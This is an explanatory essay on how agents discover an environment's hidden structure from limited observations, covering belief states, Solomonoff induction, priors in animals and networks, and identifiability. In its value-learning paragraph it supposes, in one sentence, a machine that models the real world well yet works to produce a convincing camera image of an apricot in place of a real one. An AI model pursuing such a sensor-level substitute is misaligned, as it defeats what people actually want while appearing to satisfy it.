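# Discovering the structure of an environment from limited sensory input, and what it means for general intelligence and value learning

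## What does it mean to discover an environment's structure from limited input?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives signals from its environment and chooses actions that affect that environment, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a program that plays a video game. The signals seldom describe the environment in full. A camera, for example, records a grid of brightness values, but it doesn't identify the furniture or show the room next door. To act well, the agent has to work out from such signals what its environment contains and how its own actions change it.

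Several fields study how a learner could do this. Control engineers call one version of the problem system identification, and machine-learning researchers talk about learning a world model. Soares (2015) describes the most general version in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, where an agent must use its sensory data to infer the universe that contains it. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff posed a very simple version in 1964, in which the environment sends the agent one bit per turn and the agent must predict the next.

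### The formal picture

At each moment the environment is in some hidden state $s$, which includes everything the agent does not see. The agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s' = f(s, a)$. The agent then receives an observation $x = g(s')$, which usually reflects only part of that state. The agent knows its actions and observations but never has access to the states themselves. In the hard version of the problem, it also doesn't know $f$, $g$ or what the possible states are.

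Real environments also involve chance. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) adds a noise term to each function, so that the same action in the same state can have different results and the same state can give different readings. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the resulting model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), from operations research into AI. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A POMDP includes states, actions, observations, their probabilities, and a reward, which is a number that scores how well things are going.

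In this picture, the agent and environment are separate and interact only through observations and actions. Soares objects that a real agent is made of the same stuff as its environment, and uses a small game to show that this can matter. A box holds ten prizes. The agent may take one, or it may run a very heavy computation to open the box and take them all, but a thermometer triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent runs hot. The agent's thinking can therefore affect the environment through heat, which no action $a$ records. Soares regarded a formal account without this separation as an open problem, and the version with it remains the working standard.

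### A ring of three cells

Suppose an agent is in a ring of three cells, A, B and C. Cells A and B are dark, and C is light. The agent has a sensor that reads "dark" or "light", and its only action is a step clockwise, which always moves it from A to B, from B to C, or from C to A. The agent has this map but does not know which cell it is in.

The first reading is dark. That rules out C and leaves two cells, and staring longer at the dark will not separate them. This is aliasing: two different hidden states give the same observation. A step and another reading do separate them. The agent can keep track by assigning a probability to each cell:

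| Moment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After reading dark | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After a step, before the next reading | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| If the next reading is dark | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| If the next reading is light | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the second reading is also dark, the agent began in A and is now in B. If it is light, the agent began in B and is now in C. Either way, the agent always knows where it is from then on.

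Each row of the table is a belief state, the probabilities that an agent assigns to the hidden states given all it has seen and done. Kaelbling and colleagues give the general rule for getting from one belief state $b$ to the next:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(x \mid s')\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(x \mid a, b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action, as in the third line of the table. The factor $P(x \mid s')$ then weights each state by how probable the new reading is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to one.

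When actions can fail, an agent takes longer to work out where it is. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. An attempt to move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west; at either end, a blocked move leaves it in place. An agent that starts out equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells assigns the four cells probabilities of (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). After it tries to move east and does not see the goal, these become (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second attempt with the same result, they are (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent is probably at the eastern end, but it can't be sure, since either move may have failed.

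An agent should track the probability of each place it could be, not just its best guess, partly because it should behave differently when it is lost. For example, it might look for a landmark first. Also, once the agent has correctly computed this belief state, no further detail about past readings would improve its estimate of where it is. An agent with no memory is much worse off because it must treat all places that look the same in the same way.

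Everything so far has assumed that the agent has the map. Without it, the agent in the ring receives only the readings dark, dark, light, dark, dark, light, and has to infer the three cells from them. This requires learning methods as well as the formula above. Even then, the readings may not determine the structure, which is the general problem of identifiability. For example, a ring of six cells with the three-cell pattern appearing twice would always give the same readings, so no amount of data could distinguish the two rings.

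### Three ways in which input can be limited

"Limited input" covers three different troubles, and they call for different remedies.

When an agent's sensors are few or weak, different states can look the same to it. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, called this perceptual aliasing. It does no harm when the confused states call for the same action, but it causes trouble when they call for different ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that sees only forward, but whose decision to back up should depend on whether there is a battery charger behind it. Whitehead and Ballard showed that such cases disrupt reinforcement learning, the family of methods in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Those methods estimate how good each action is in each situation, and an aliased agent blends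 two situations into one estimate that may be right for neither. The agent in their study could also attend to only a few objects at a time, so it had to look at the right ones to learn the task, but it had to know the task already to tell which ones were right.

The usual remedy for weak sensors is to remember past readings, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. A sensor with two possible readings can produce more than a million different histories in twenty steps, so finding the distinctions that matter can itself be difficult.

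A learner may also have little experience to work with. A robot that learns by trial and error in the physical world learns slowly and can break things, and Zhu adds that many situations cannot be reset for another try. With few samples, many explanations fit. For example, the readings dark, dark, light could come from a ring of three cells, a ring of thirty, or a single room with an unreliable lamp. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method does better on average than any other if any rule could have generated the data. A learner with little data therefore depends on its prior, which is what it assumes before seeing any data. It also benefits a good deal from choosing its experiments well.

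Finally, the agent may not know what its sensors are. *Bootstrap learning of foundational representations* (Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, 2006) starts from a robot with uninterpreted sensors and motors. The robot receives a long list of numbers without being told which come from the same instrument or from adjacent sensors, and it can send motor signals without knowing what they move. Even with excellent sensors and years of experience, such a robot might be unable to follow a wall, because it must first work out how its own body is arranged. A related difficulty arises later, when people want to know which of the variables a machine has built for itself stands for something they care about.

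### What counts as structure

The most basic discovery is that an environment exists. Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, simulated an agent with one motor, which turned a sensor that measured the distance to a wall. While the wall stays still, each motor position always gives the same reading. The agent's own movements account for everything it senses, so it has no reason to suppose that anything else exists. If the wall sometimes moves, the same motor position gives different readings at different times. These readings fall into groups, one for each position of the wall, and no motor command takes the agent from one group to another, so something outside the agent must cause the change. A clustering method correctly sorted the agent's experience by wall position, for fifteen positions, but it depended on the wall moving less often than the sensor did.

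Other kinds of structure build on this. The layout of the sensors describes which ones measure the same sort of thing and which are neighbours. Space lets an agent treat a thousand different camera images as views from places on one map. Hidden states, like the two dark cells, look the same, but the agent has to tell them apart. Objects are parts of the scene that move together and persist when out of sight. Rules describe how states change, and correspond to $f$ in the formal picture.

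Discovering causes takes more than noticing which events regularly follow others. A falling barometer comes before rain, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain, and an agent that only watches may not find this out. An agent that acts can learn more, but Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even exact probabilities for the effects of every action do not in general determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

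### Predicting the next reading and knowing what produces it

A world model is an internal model that predicts how the environment changes under the agent's actions. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, counting any approximation of the transition probabilities whose error stays within a stated bound. Zhu uses the term more broadly, for almost any learned representation of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires only that a network represent the current state of the world, and leaves actions aside. None of these definitions requires a full copy of the environment. In Li and colleagues' example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room and the model is the robot's position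 on a simple floor plan.

A learned model seldom comes with labels such as "cell A". It encodes the history of observations and actions into internal variables, called a latent representation, which may not match the true hidden states one for one. The model's predictions may not even depend on these variables. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) describes a "leaky" design in which the predictor receives the raw history as well as the latent variables. The predictor can then be accurate using the history alone, so its accuracy is not evidence that the latent variables contain anything useful.

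A table with three entries can predict every reading in the ring without representing the cells: after light and then dark, expect dark; after dark and dark, expect light; after dark and then light, expect dark. If someone puts a second lamp in cell B, the readings become dark, light, light, and every entry in the table is either wrong or never used. An agent that had modelled the cells would only need to revise the brightness of B. Li and colleagues make the same point with a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves. They write that it seems unhelpful to credit this program with a model of the game.

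In the classic example, from astronomy, Kepler's ellipses predicted where the planets would be, and Newton's laws gave the forces that put them there and applied to much else. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. But when they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, the forces were wrong, and the law of gravity they implied changed from one slice of the data to another. A lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, since the training set contained 20 billion tokens (the units into which such networks divide their input).

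Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *From Kepler to Newton*. Their network fitted ellipses when it could use a long stretch of past positions, but it came to represent the forces when they limited it to the immediate past and also changed how it handled coordinates. So the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of transformers, but it does show that good predictions alone are poor evidence of what a system has discovered, and that a new task or a changed environment is a better test.

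### Why the capacity matters

One reason the subject matters is the claim that a general agent, one able to reach many different goals, needs this capacity. Richens and colleagues proved a version of this claim, showing that any agent that does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof assumes that the agent fully observes its environment, which the agent in the ring cannot do. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, and Nayebi have since extended the argument to partial observation, though Nayebi notes that good performance there is not enough to recover the hidden rules by which the environment changes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposing view in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can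 arise without internal representations.

The other claim is that value learning, the attempt to have a machine infer what people want from evidence instead of writing it down in advance, requires a model of the environment. People mostly want the environment to be a certain way. In the example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, they want a real apricot on a plate, not a convincing camera image of one. A machine that modelled only its own sensor readings could not represent the difference. The claim is only that the model is necessary, since a machine could model apricots and plates very well and still work to produce the image.

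## How much can a little data settle, and what must be assumed beforehand?

A yes-or-no observation can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining explanations. Forty observations that each rule out half are enough to single out one explanation from a trillion, since $2^{40}$ is slightly more than a trillion. By this count, even a cheap camera, which delivers millions of bits a second, should settle almost any question within moments.

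Most observations fall well short of halving. Suppose that hypotheses holding a share $p$ of the agent's belief predict a dark reading and the rest predict a light one. The agent should expect dark with probability $p$, which would remove the share $1-p$, and light with probability $1-p$, which would remove the share $p$. On average the reading removes

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

of the agent's belief. This is largest when $p$ is one half, where it also equals one half. If 99% of the belief is on dark, the average falls to about 2%, and singling out one hypothesis from a trillion takes roughly 500 such readings instead of 40. A reading that every hypothesis predicts removes nothing, which is why the agent in the ring learns no more by staring at a dark cell.

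The count also requires a list of hypotheses to rule out, which an agent in an unknown environment doesn't have. One way to make such a list is to include every rule that a computer could follow.

### Solomonoff induction

That was Solomonoff's answer to his own game of predicting the next bit. Every computer program is a hypothesis about where the bits come from. A program that is $\ell$ bits long starts with the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves it. As observations arrive, the agent discards every program whose output disagrees with them. The weight that survives the observations $x$ is

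$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

where $U$ is the computer that runs the programs and $x*$ means any output that begins with $x$. (The sum leaves out programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one.) The probability that the next bit is 1 is then $M(x1)/M(x)$, the share of the surviving weight whose programs print a 1 next.

Suppose an agent has seen the readings dark, dark, light, dark, dark, light. A 20-bit program repeats "dark, dark, light" for ever, and a 40-bit program prints it twice and then prints only "light" (the lengths are invented). Both fit the readings so far, but the shorter program has $2^{20}$ times the weight, so between these two the agent favours dark as the next reading by about a million to one. If the next reading is light, the shorter program is ruled out and only the longer one remains.

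*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) derives the weights by treating all programs alike, without assuming that simpler ones are more likely. If every string of 100 bits gets the same weight, a program's weight depends on how many strings begin with it. A 10-bit program runs the same whatever the other 90 bits are, so $2^{90}$ strings begin with it. Only $2^{80}$ strings begin with a given 20-bit program, so its total weight is 1,024 times smaller.

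Solomonoff proved how well this works 14 years after he proposed it. At each step, compare the probability that the method gives to the next bit with the true probability, and square the difference. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the bound on the expected total of these squared errors:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} S_n \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

Here $S_n$ is the expected squared error at step $n$, and $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For $K = 1{,}000$, the total is at most about 347, however long the sequence runs. Each error of one half or more adds at least a quarter to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 1,390.

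In the proof, the true program has a weight of about $2^{-K}$ in the mixture, so the mixture gives any sequence at least $2^{-K}$ times its true probability. On a logarithmic scale, this limits the method's total shortfall to $K \ln 2$, and the squared error at each step is at most half of the expected shortfall at that step. When the environment involves no chance, counting gives a similar result. If the agent always guesses the bit that has more weight, each wrong guess removes at least half of the surviving weight. The true program is never removed, so the surviving weight can't fall below $2^{-K}$, and the agent makes at most $K$ wrong guesses.

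But a thousand bits is only 125 characters of text, and the program has to produce the agent's actual readings. It must therefore describe the laws of nature and also where the sensor is, what it is pointing at and how it turns light into numbers. If this takes a billion bits, the limit on the total error rises to about 347 million. The bound also doesn't limit when the errors occur, so they may come when they do the most harm.

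No machine can carry out the method exactly. A program that has run for a year without printing anything might print the right bit tomorrow, and there is no general way to tell whether it will. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a neater proof by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute the method's predictions. A slightly longer program could then run it and, at every step, print the bit with the lower predicted probability. The method would be off by at least one half each time, so its total error would grow without limit. This contradicts the bound, which guarantees a finite total error on any sequence produced by a program of finite length.

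A computer can approximate $M(x)$ by repeatedly raising its estimate towards the true value, although it can never determine how close the estimate is. Other approximations restrict the hypotheses considered. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (Franz, 2015) describes one by Joel Veness and colleagues that considered only rules in which the next symbol depends on a limited number of recent ones. It learned Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker, with no programming specific to any of them.

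### An alien message and a falling apple

In the 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the gap between this theoretical limit and what people do with their data is enormous. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each becoming either brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People read the changes as bits. After five hours they notice that the sequence roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid. When the flickering stops, after about a month and a half, they have 4,194,304 bits.

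They look for short rules that predict the grid. To avoid fooling themselves, they give the first 32 rows to students who have never seen the data, and the students build a model and test it on the other 224. Two theories survive. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a pattern in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough for them to drop the automaton theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate. By the fifth, the new grids look almost exactly as expected.

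Yudkowsky then claimed that, in our own world, an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one.

The physicist who blogs as titotal objected that the frames don't contain the evidence. In Newton's theory, any two apples attract each other, but the force between two ordinary apples half a metre apart is around ten billion times weaker than a gentle breeze. On video the apples fall side by side, which looks like evidence against attraction between masses to anyone who doesn't know about the Earth. The camera might equally be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Explaining the fall by attraction between masses requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, and a preference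 for simple explanations counts against that. More footage adds little, since frame 21 mostly repeats information from the first 20. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind.

titotal also illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, and later revealed that both were computer graphics. The software that made them involved neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have worked out either theory from them.

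The objection is strong against the idea that a few frames would establish general relativity. But Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be under consideration, and a hypothesis can be under consideration with a very small probability. Titotal also conceded, among other things, that two frames of a slightly turning apple might be enough to infer solid, three-dimensional objects.

In a 2022 forum debate about the story, an engineer raised a different problem, using the example of a one-megabyte file of telemetry, a stream of readings from a machine. The file compresses well, so it clearly has structure. Someone might notice that a group of four bytes changes only slightly from one record to the next. But those bytes could be one whole number, one decimal number, or two readings from a pair of duplicate sensors. They could give a pressure in kilopascals or in pounds per square inch,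 or a raw count that can't be interpreted without that sensor's calibration table. The engineer concluded that someone could recover the structure of such a file but not its meaning.

Defenders of the story answered that an image is easier to decode than telemetry because it comes from a great many nearly identical sensors, and neighbouring sensors usually give similar readings. A patient reader can therefore find the width of the picture by trying different widths. One defender added that predicting data well and understanding it are usually the same thing. The engineer replied that the number of possible formats becomes enormous when the reader can assume nothing about them, and that real reverse engineers get around this by experimenting. They enter a known date into the program that writes the file and look for the bytes that change. Both sides accepted that this works. An agent that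 can act on its environment can experiment in the same way, and it can often establish what a signal means for its own purposes without learning the official units.

### Two tests on real bits

Forum members also tried the experiment. In June 2022 one of them posted a file of 2,095 numbers with a cover story about aliens, and gave the others two weeks to find the program that had generated it. They found it in two days. The program started with three numbers and repeatedly applied a short rule, which took two numbers $x$ and $y$ from a queue and added $xy+1$, $x-y$ and $y-x$ to the end, or halved a number that had grown too large. The organiser later thought the puzzle had been too easy, because the numbers were in a standard computer format and the file recorded every step. The follow-up, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author expected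 nobody to solve it, and wanted to show how hard it is for people to work out even fairly simple programs from their output. A short rule can have a large weight in Solomonoff's sum and still be very hard to find.

*An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (Zenil, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search for a picture's shape. One case was the message that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974, a string of 1,679 bits that forms a picture when arranged in 73 rows of 23. The method lays the bits out in grids of many widths and estimates the length of the shortest program that could produce each grid. The estimate drops sharply at the right width, because wrong widths scramble the picture and make it look random.

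The method's first choice was correct for four of six test images, and the right answer was among the top three for all six. In a larger test on 102 photographs, the correct dimensions had the lowest complexity score in 80% of cases. For the small Arecibo picture, the dip was still visible after the team randomised 3% of the bits, but it disappeared when they randomised more.

So a receiver who doesn't know a message's format can work out its layout from the raw bits. The receiver still has to assume that the message is compressible, that the sender isn't trying to deceive, and, in these tests, that the bits form a two-dimensional picture. The method also recovers only the layout, so it can find the 23 columns of the Arecibo message but not that one of the shapes depicts a human being.

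### Why some prior is unavoidable

Assumptions of this kind can't be avoided altogether, and a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem shows why. A corridor has twelve cells, each dark or light, and an agent has seen two of them. There are 1,024 ways to fill in the other ten. Any given unseen cell is dark in 512 of these and light in the other 512, so the agent's guess about it is right in half of the cases, however it uses the two cells it has seen. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the general result in the 1990s, which is that every learner's accuracy on examples it hasn't seen is 50% when averaged over all possible yes-or-no labellings.

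The average treats all labellings as equally likely, which assumes that the world has no patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that data from such a world would be very unlike real data. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings can be compressed by 20 bits or more, whereas ordinary datasets can be compressed a great deal. A learner that expects simple patterns will do badly on most conceivable datasets, but those datasets rarely occur in practice.

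They also found that neural networks have this bias to a surprising degree, even outside the field they were designed for. The team converted each row of tables on airline delays and advertising clicks into a small picture, then trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. Although the pictures had no meaningful spatial layout, the networks fitted the true labels more readily than random ones, and the team could prove limits on the networks' error on new data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences that have short formulas. Untrained language models with random weights also gave these sequences higher probability.

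One broad preference for simplicity may therefore work in many environments, although people once thought each needed its own specially designed learner. The preference is still an assumption, because the evidence that the world is simple comes from past observations. Using those observations to predict that the world will stay simple relies on the kind of inference that needs justifying. Goldblum and colleagues trace this problem to David Hume in 1748.

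"Simple" also needs a definite meaning. Solomonoff's method defines it by program length, which is a weakness because program length depends on the programming language. In most languages, it takes less code to print zeros forever than to print ten zeros and then ones. But someone could design a language in which the second is a basic command and the first takes several lines. After seeing ten zeros, an agent that measured simplicity in that language would expect a one.

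The standard defence is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. If a 500-bit program can translate one language into another, then switching languages adds at most about 500 bits to $K$, and in the example above the limit on the total error rises from 347 to about 520. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts this for the ideal method but shows that two computable approximations, the kind a real machine could run, may never come to agree if they start from different languages, however much data they see. Neth argues that defenders therefore can't have a method that a machine can use and whose starting point eventually stops mattering. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests using only "natural" languages, without strange built-in commands, but concedes that nobody has rigorously defined "natural".

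Animals are the obvious place to look for starting points that work with little data.

### What animals start with

The size of the human genome doesn't settle what is in it, though Franz concludes from its size that the algorithm behind human intelligence must be simple. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, which he works out as 715 megabytes. He also repeats an estimate by the computer scientist Anthony Berglas that the differences relevant to intelligence between humans and chimpanzees might fit into 11 kilobytes. The genome is certainly too small to list the brain's around a hundred trillion connections one by one. But 715 megabytes is about six billion bits, which leaves room for a great deal of inborn knowledge. The length of a genetic program also depends on the cells that run it, just as the length of a computer program depends on the language it is written in.

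Experiments are more informative. In 1988 Mriganka Sur, Preston Garraghty and Anna Roe operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. When the ferrets had grown up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. Some responded best to edges at a particular angle or to movement in a particular direction, as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur showed rewired ferrets lights in the part of the visual field that only the rerouted pathway served. The ferrets responded as if they had seen a light, not heard a sound. They could also tell striped patterns apart, though less sharply than with normal vision.

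Franz cites the 1988 experiment as a sign that the brain is a general processor for many kinds of data. The experiment shows that a piece of cortex can take on much of its function from its input, but not that the cortex started out blank. The eye was normal and had already turned light into signals about contrast. The auditory cortex has the same layered structure as the visual cortex, and both may have inherited the same way of learning. A third study from Sur's group, also published in 2000, found that the map of edge directions in the rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal one, so the original wiring still affected the result.

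Newly hatched chicks allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can control everything they have ever seen. In a 2013 study, Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers whose walls were display screens. For their first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one, shown from a 60-degree range of viewpoints. In the second week, two screens showed different objects, and Wood measured which one each chick stayed near. Most chicks recognised the object from their first week when it was shown from new angles.

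The chicks' success is weaker evidence for inborn knowledge of objects if one object seen from one side is enough to learn from, and a 2023 study by Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood suggests it may be. The researchers rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, recorded what a chick moving around inside would see, and trained vision transformers on the images. Vision transformers are general-purpose image networks with no built-in notion of an object. The training used no labels, only the fact that images close together in time tend to show the same thing. The networks then solved the chicks' recognition task, although the researchers read out their answers with a small classifier trained on labelled examples, which chicks don't get.

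It also matters that the networks learned from closeness in time. The Woods reported in 2018 that chicks depend on something similar. Chicks raised with a smoothly moving object recognised it from new angles, but chicks whose object changed abruptly between views were worse at this and at telling it from other objects. An expectation of smooth change is a prior, but a much less specific one than an inborn idea of an object. It is useful in the physical world, and robots that work out the layout of their own sensors also rely on it.

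### Innate structure or learning from scratch

Studies with children's head cameras extend the comparison to people. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from one child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames with the words spoken at the time. When tested, it picked the image that went with a word from a set of four 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Also in 2024, Emin Orhan and Lake trained networks without labels on about 200 hours of video from one child. On average, their best models reached around 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

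These results come from a small fraction of what a child sees and hears, and the networks couldn't move around, point at things or ask questions. They also had help that no child gets, because the transcripts had already divided a continuous stream of sound into words. When Bria Long and colleagues trained models on BabyView, a larger and sharper set of children's head-camera recordings, the models improved with more data but still performed worse than models trained on curated collections, especially for vision.

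Nativists hold that evolution supplies specific knowledge about the world. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls this core knowledge and includes objects, agents, number and geometry in it. ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out unfamiliar games, limits what players need to know beforehand to a similar list. On this view, a network needs hundreds of hours of video to reach part of a toddler's ability because it lacks the toddler's innate knowledge. Nativists can also point to abilities that appear before an animal could have learned them from visual experience. Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato reported in 2005 that chicks hatched in darkness preferred to approach a cluster of dots that moved like a walking animal, even though they had never seen one.

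Researchers who favour learning from scratch reply that general learning methods keep acquiring knowledge that was supposed to be inborn. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested video models on clips in which something impossible happens, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A model that had learned to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos made larger prediction errors on the impossible clips than on matching possible ones, and a version trained on only a week of video still did better than chance. The team argued that this challenges the view that core knowledge has to be hardwired. But models that predicted individual pixels did little better than guessing. The successful model predicted its own latent representation of the missing parts, so what its designers chose to have it predict made a large difference.

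Both camps therefore rely on priors, as any learner must under the no-free-lunch theorem, but they disagree about how specific those priors need to be. The machine results are good evidence that an expectation of smooth change and a suitable prediction task can replace some of the knowledge nativists thought was built in. They are weaker evidence about animals, because a network that learns a skill from a chick's input doesn't show that the chick learned it the same way. The results from chicks hatched in darkness suggest that innate preferences and learning both play a role. A preference for things that move like animals contains almost no information about what a hen looks like, but it would lead a chick to its mother, whose appearance it could then learn.

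## When do observations determine the hidden structure?

More data usually rules out more explanations, but it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same results for every possible observation, like the rings of three and six cells. We could choose the ring of three by using a prior that favours small rings, but that preference would be an assumption.

Statisticians call a model identifiable when different hidden structures always produce different data. If $\theta$ stands for the hidden structure and $P_\theta$ for the probabilities it gives to all possible observations, the condition is

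$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with two coins. An ordinary biased coin has one unknown, its probability of heads, and enough tosses reveal it. The other coin is a computer program that draws a number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so no number of tosses can reveal $\mu$ or $\sigma$.

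Identifiability is a property of the model, so a better learning algorithm can't make an unidentifiable model identifiable. Some ambiguity is harmless, such as which cell of the ring an agent calls "A". Researchers therefore usually ask for identifiability up to stated changes, such as reordering or rescaling the variables. Ambiguity is more harmful when it mixes variables that someone needs to keep apart, such as a robot's position and the brightness of the room.

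### A rotation that leaves no trace

Suppose the environment has two independent hidden variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a cloud of samples is round and looks the same after any rotation. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

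$$u_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ each have variance 1, and their covariance is $\tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so they have all the statistical properties of $s_1$ and $s_2$. If some mixture of $s_1$ and $s_2$ produces the agent's readings, another mixture of $u_1$ and $u_2$ produces the same readings. An agent could conclude that its world consists of "position plus brightness" and "position minus brightness", and no reading would be inconsistent with that conclusion.

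Other distributions do show the rotation. Two independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. When $u_1$ is near its largest or smallest value, $u_2$ must be close to zero, so the rotated variables are not independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods that use this dependence to separate mixed signals. It provably works when the mixing is linear and the hidden variables are not Gaussian.

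Cameras and most other sensors are not linear, so the guarantee does not hold for them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can take any form. They published a fuller account in 1999.

A construction by Georges Darmois produces such solutions. For example, in data on the heights and weights of a large population, we can replace each person's weight with the fraction of people of the same height who weigh less. This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height, and height and rank together still determine weight. Height and rank could therefore be the independent hidden variables. But the same method also works starting from weight, or from height plus twice the weight, and gives a different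 pair each time. Stretching the variables can then give them any distribution, so knowing that the true ones are not Gaussian doesn't help identify them.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) applied this to "disentangled" representations, a popular goal in machine learning, in which each learned variable follows one factor in the world. The paper proved that for any two or more independent hidden variables with a density, infinitely many transformations leave their distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. So a learner that sees only the observations can't tell which set of variables is the real one.

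The theorem allows success in practice if the learner's built-in assumptions suit the data. To see how often that happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the method did. Some models were well disentangled, but the team found no reliable way to identify them without labels for the true factors.

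### What restores identifiability

These negative results ignore the order of the observations, but an agent receives its observations in sequence. Suppose that $s_1$ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next, and $s_2$ changes faster, with a correlation of 0.5. The rotated variables are still uncorrelated at any single moment. But the covariance between $u_1$ now and $u_2$ a moment ago is $\tfrac12(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.2$, whereas for the true variables it is zero. The agent can therefore reject the rotation. If both correlations were 0.7, the covariance would be $\tfrac12(0.7 - 0.7) = 0$ and the agent could not detect the rotation.

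Versions of this argument also work when the mixing is nonlinear. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Henning Sprekeler and colleagues gave what was probably the first such proof in 2014, for hidden variables that each have a different pattern of correlation over time. In 2017 Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka instead required that the variables depend strongly enough on their own past and are far enough from Gaussian. The agent then recovers each variable separately, although it may number them in a different order, flip their signs or stretch their scales. Expecting smooth change, as the chicks seemed to do, may be useful partly for this reason.

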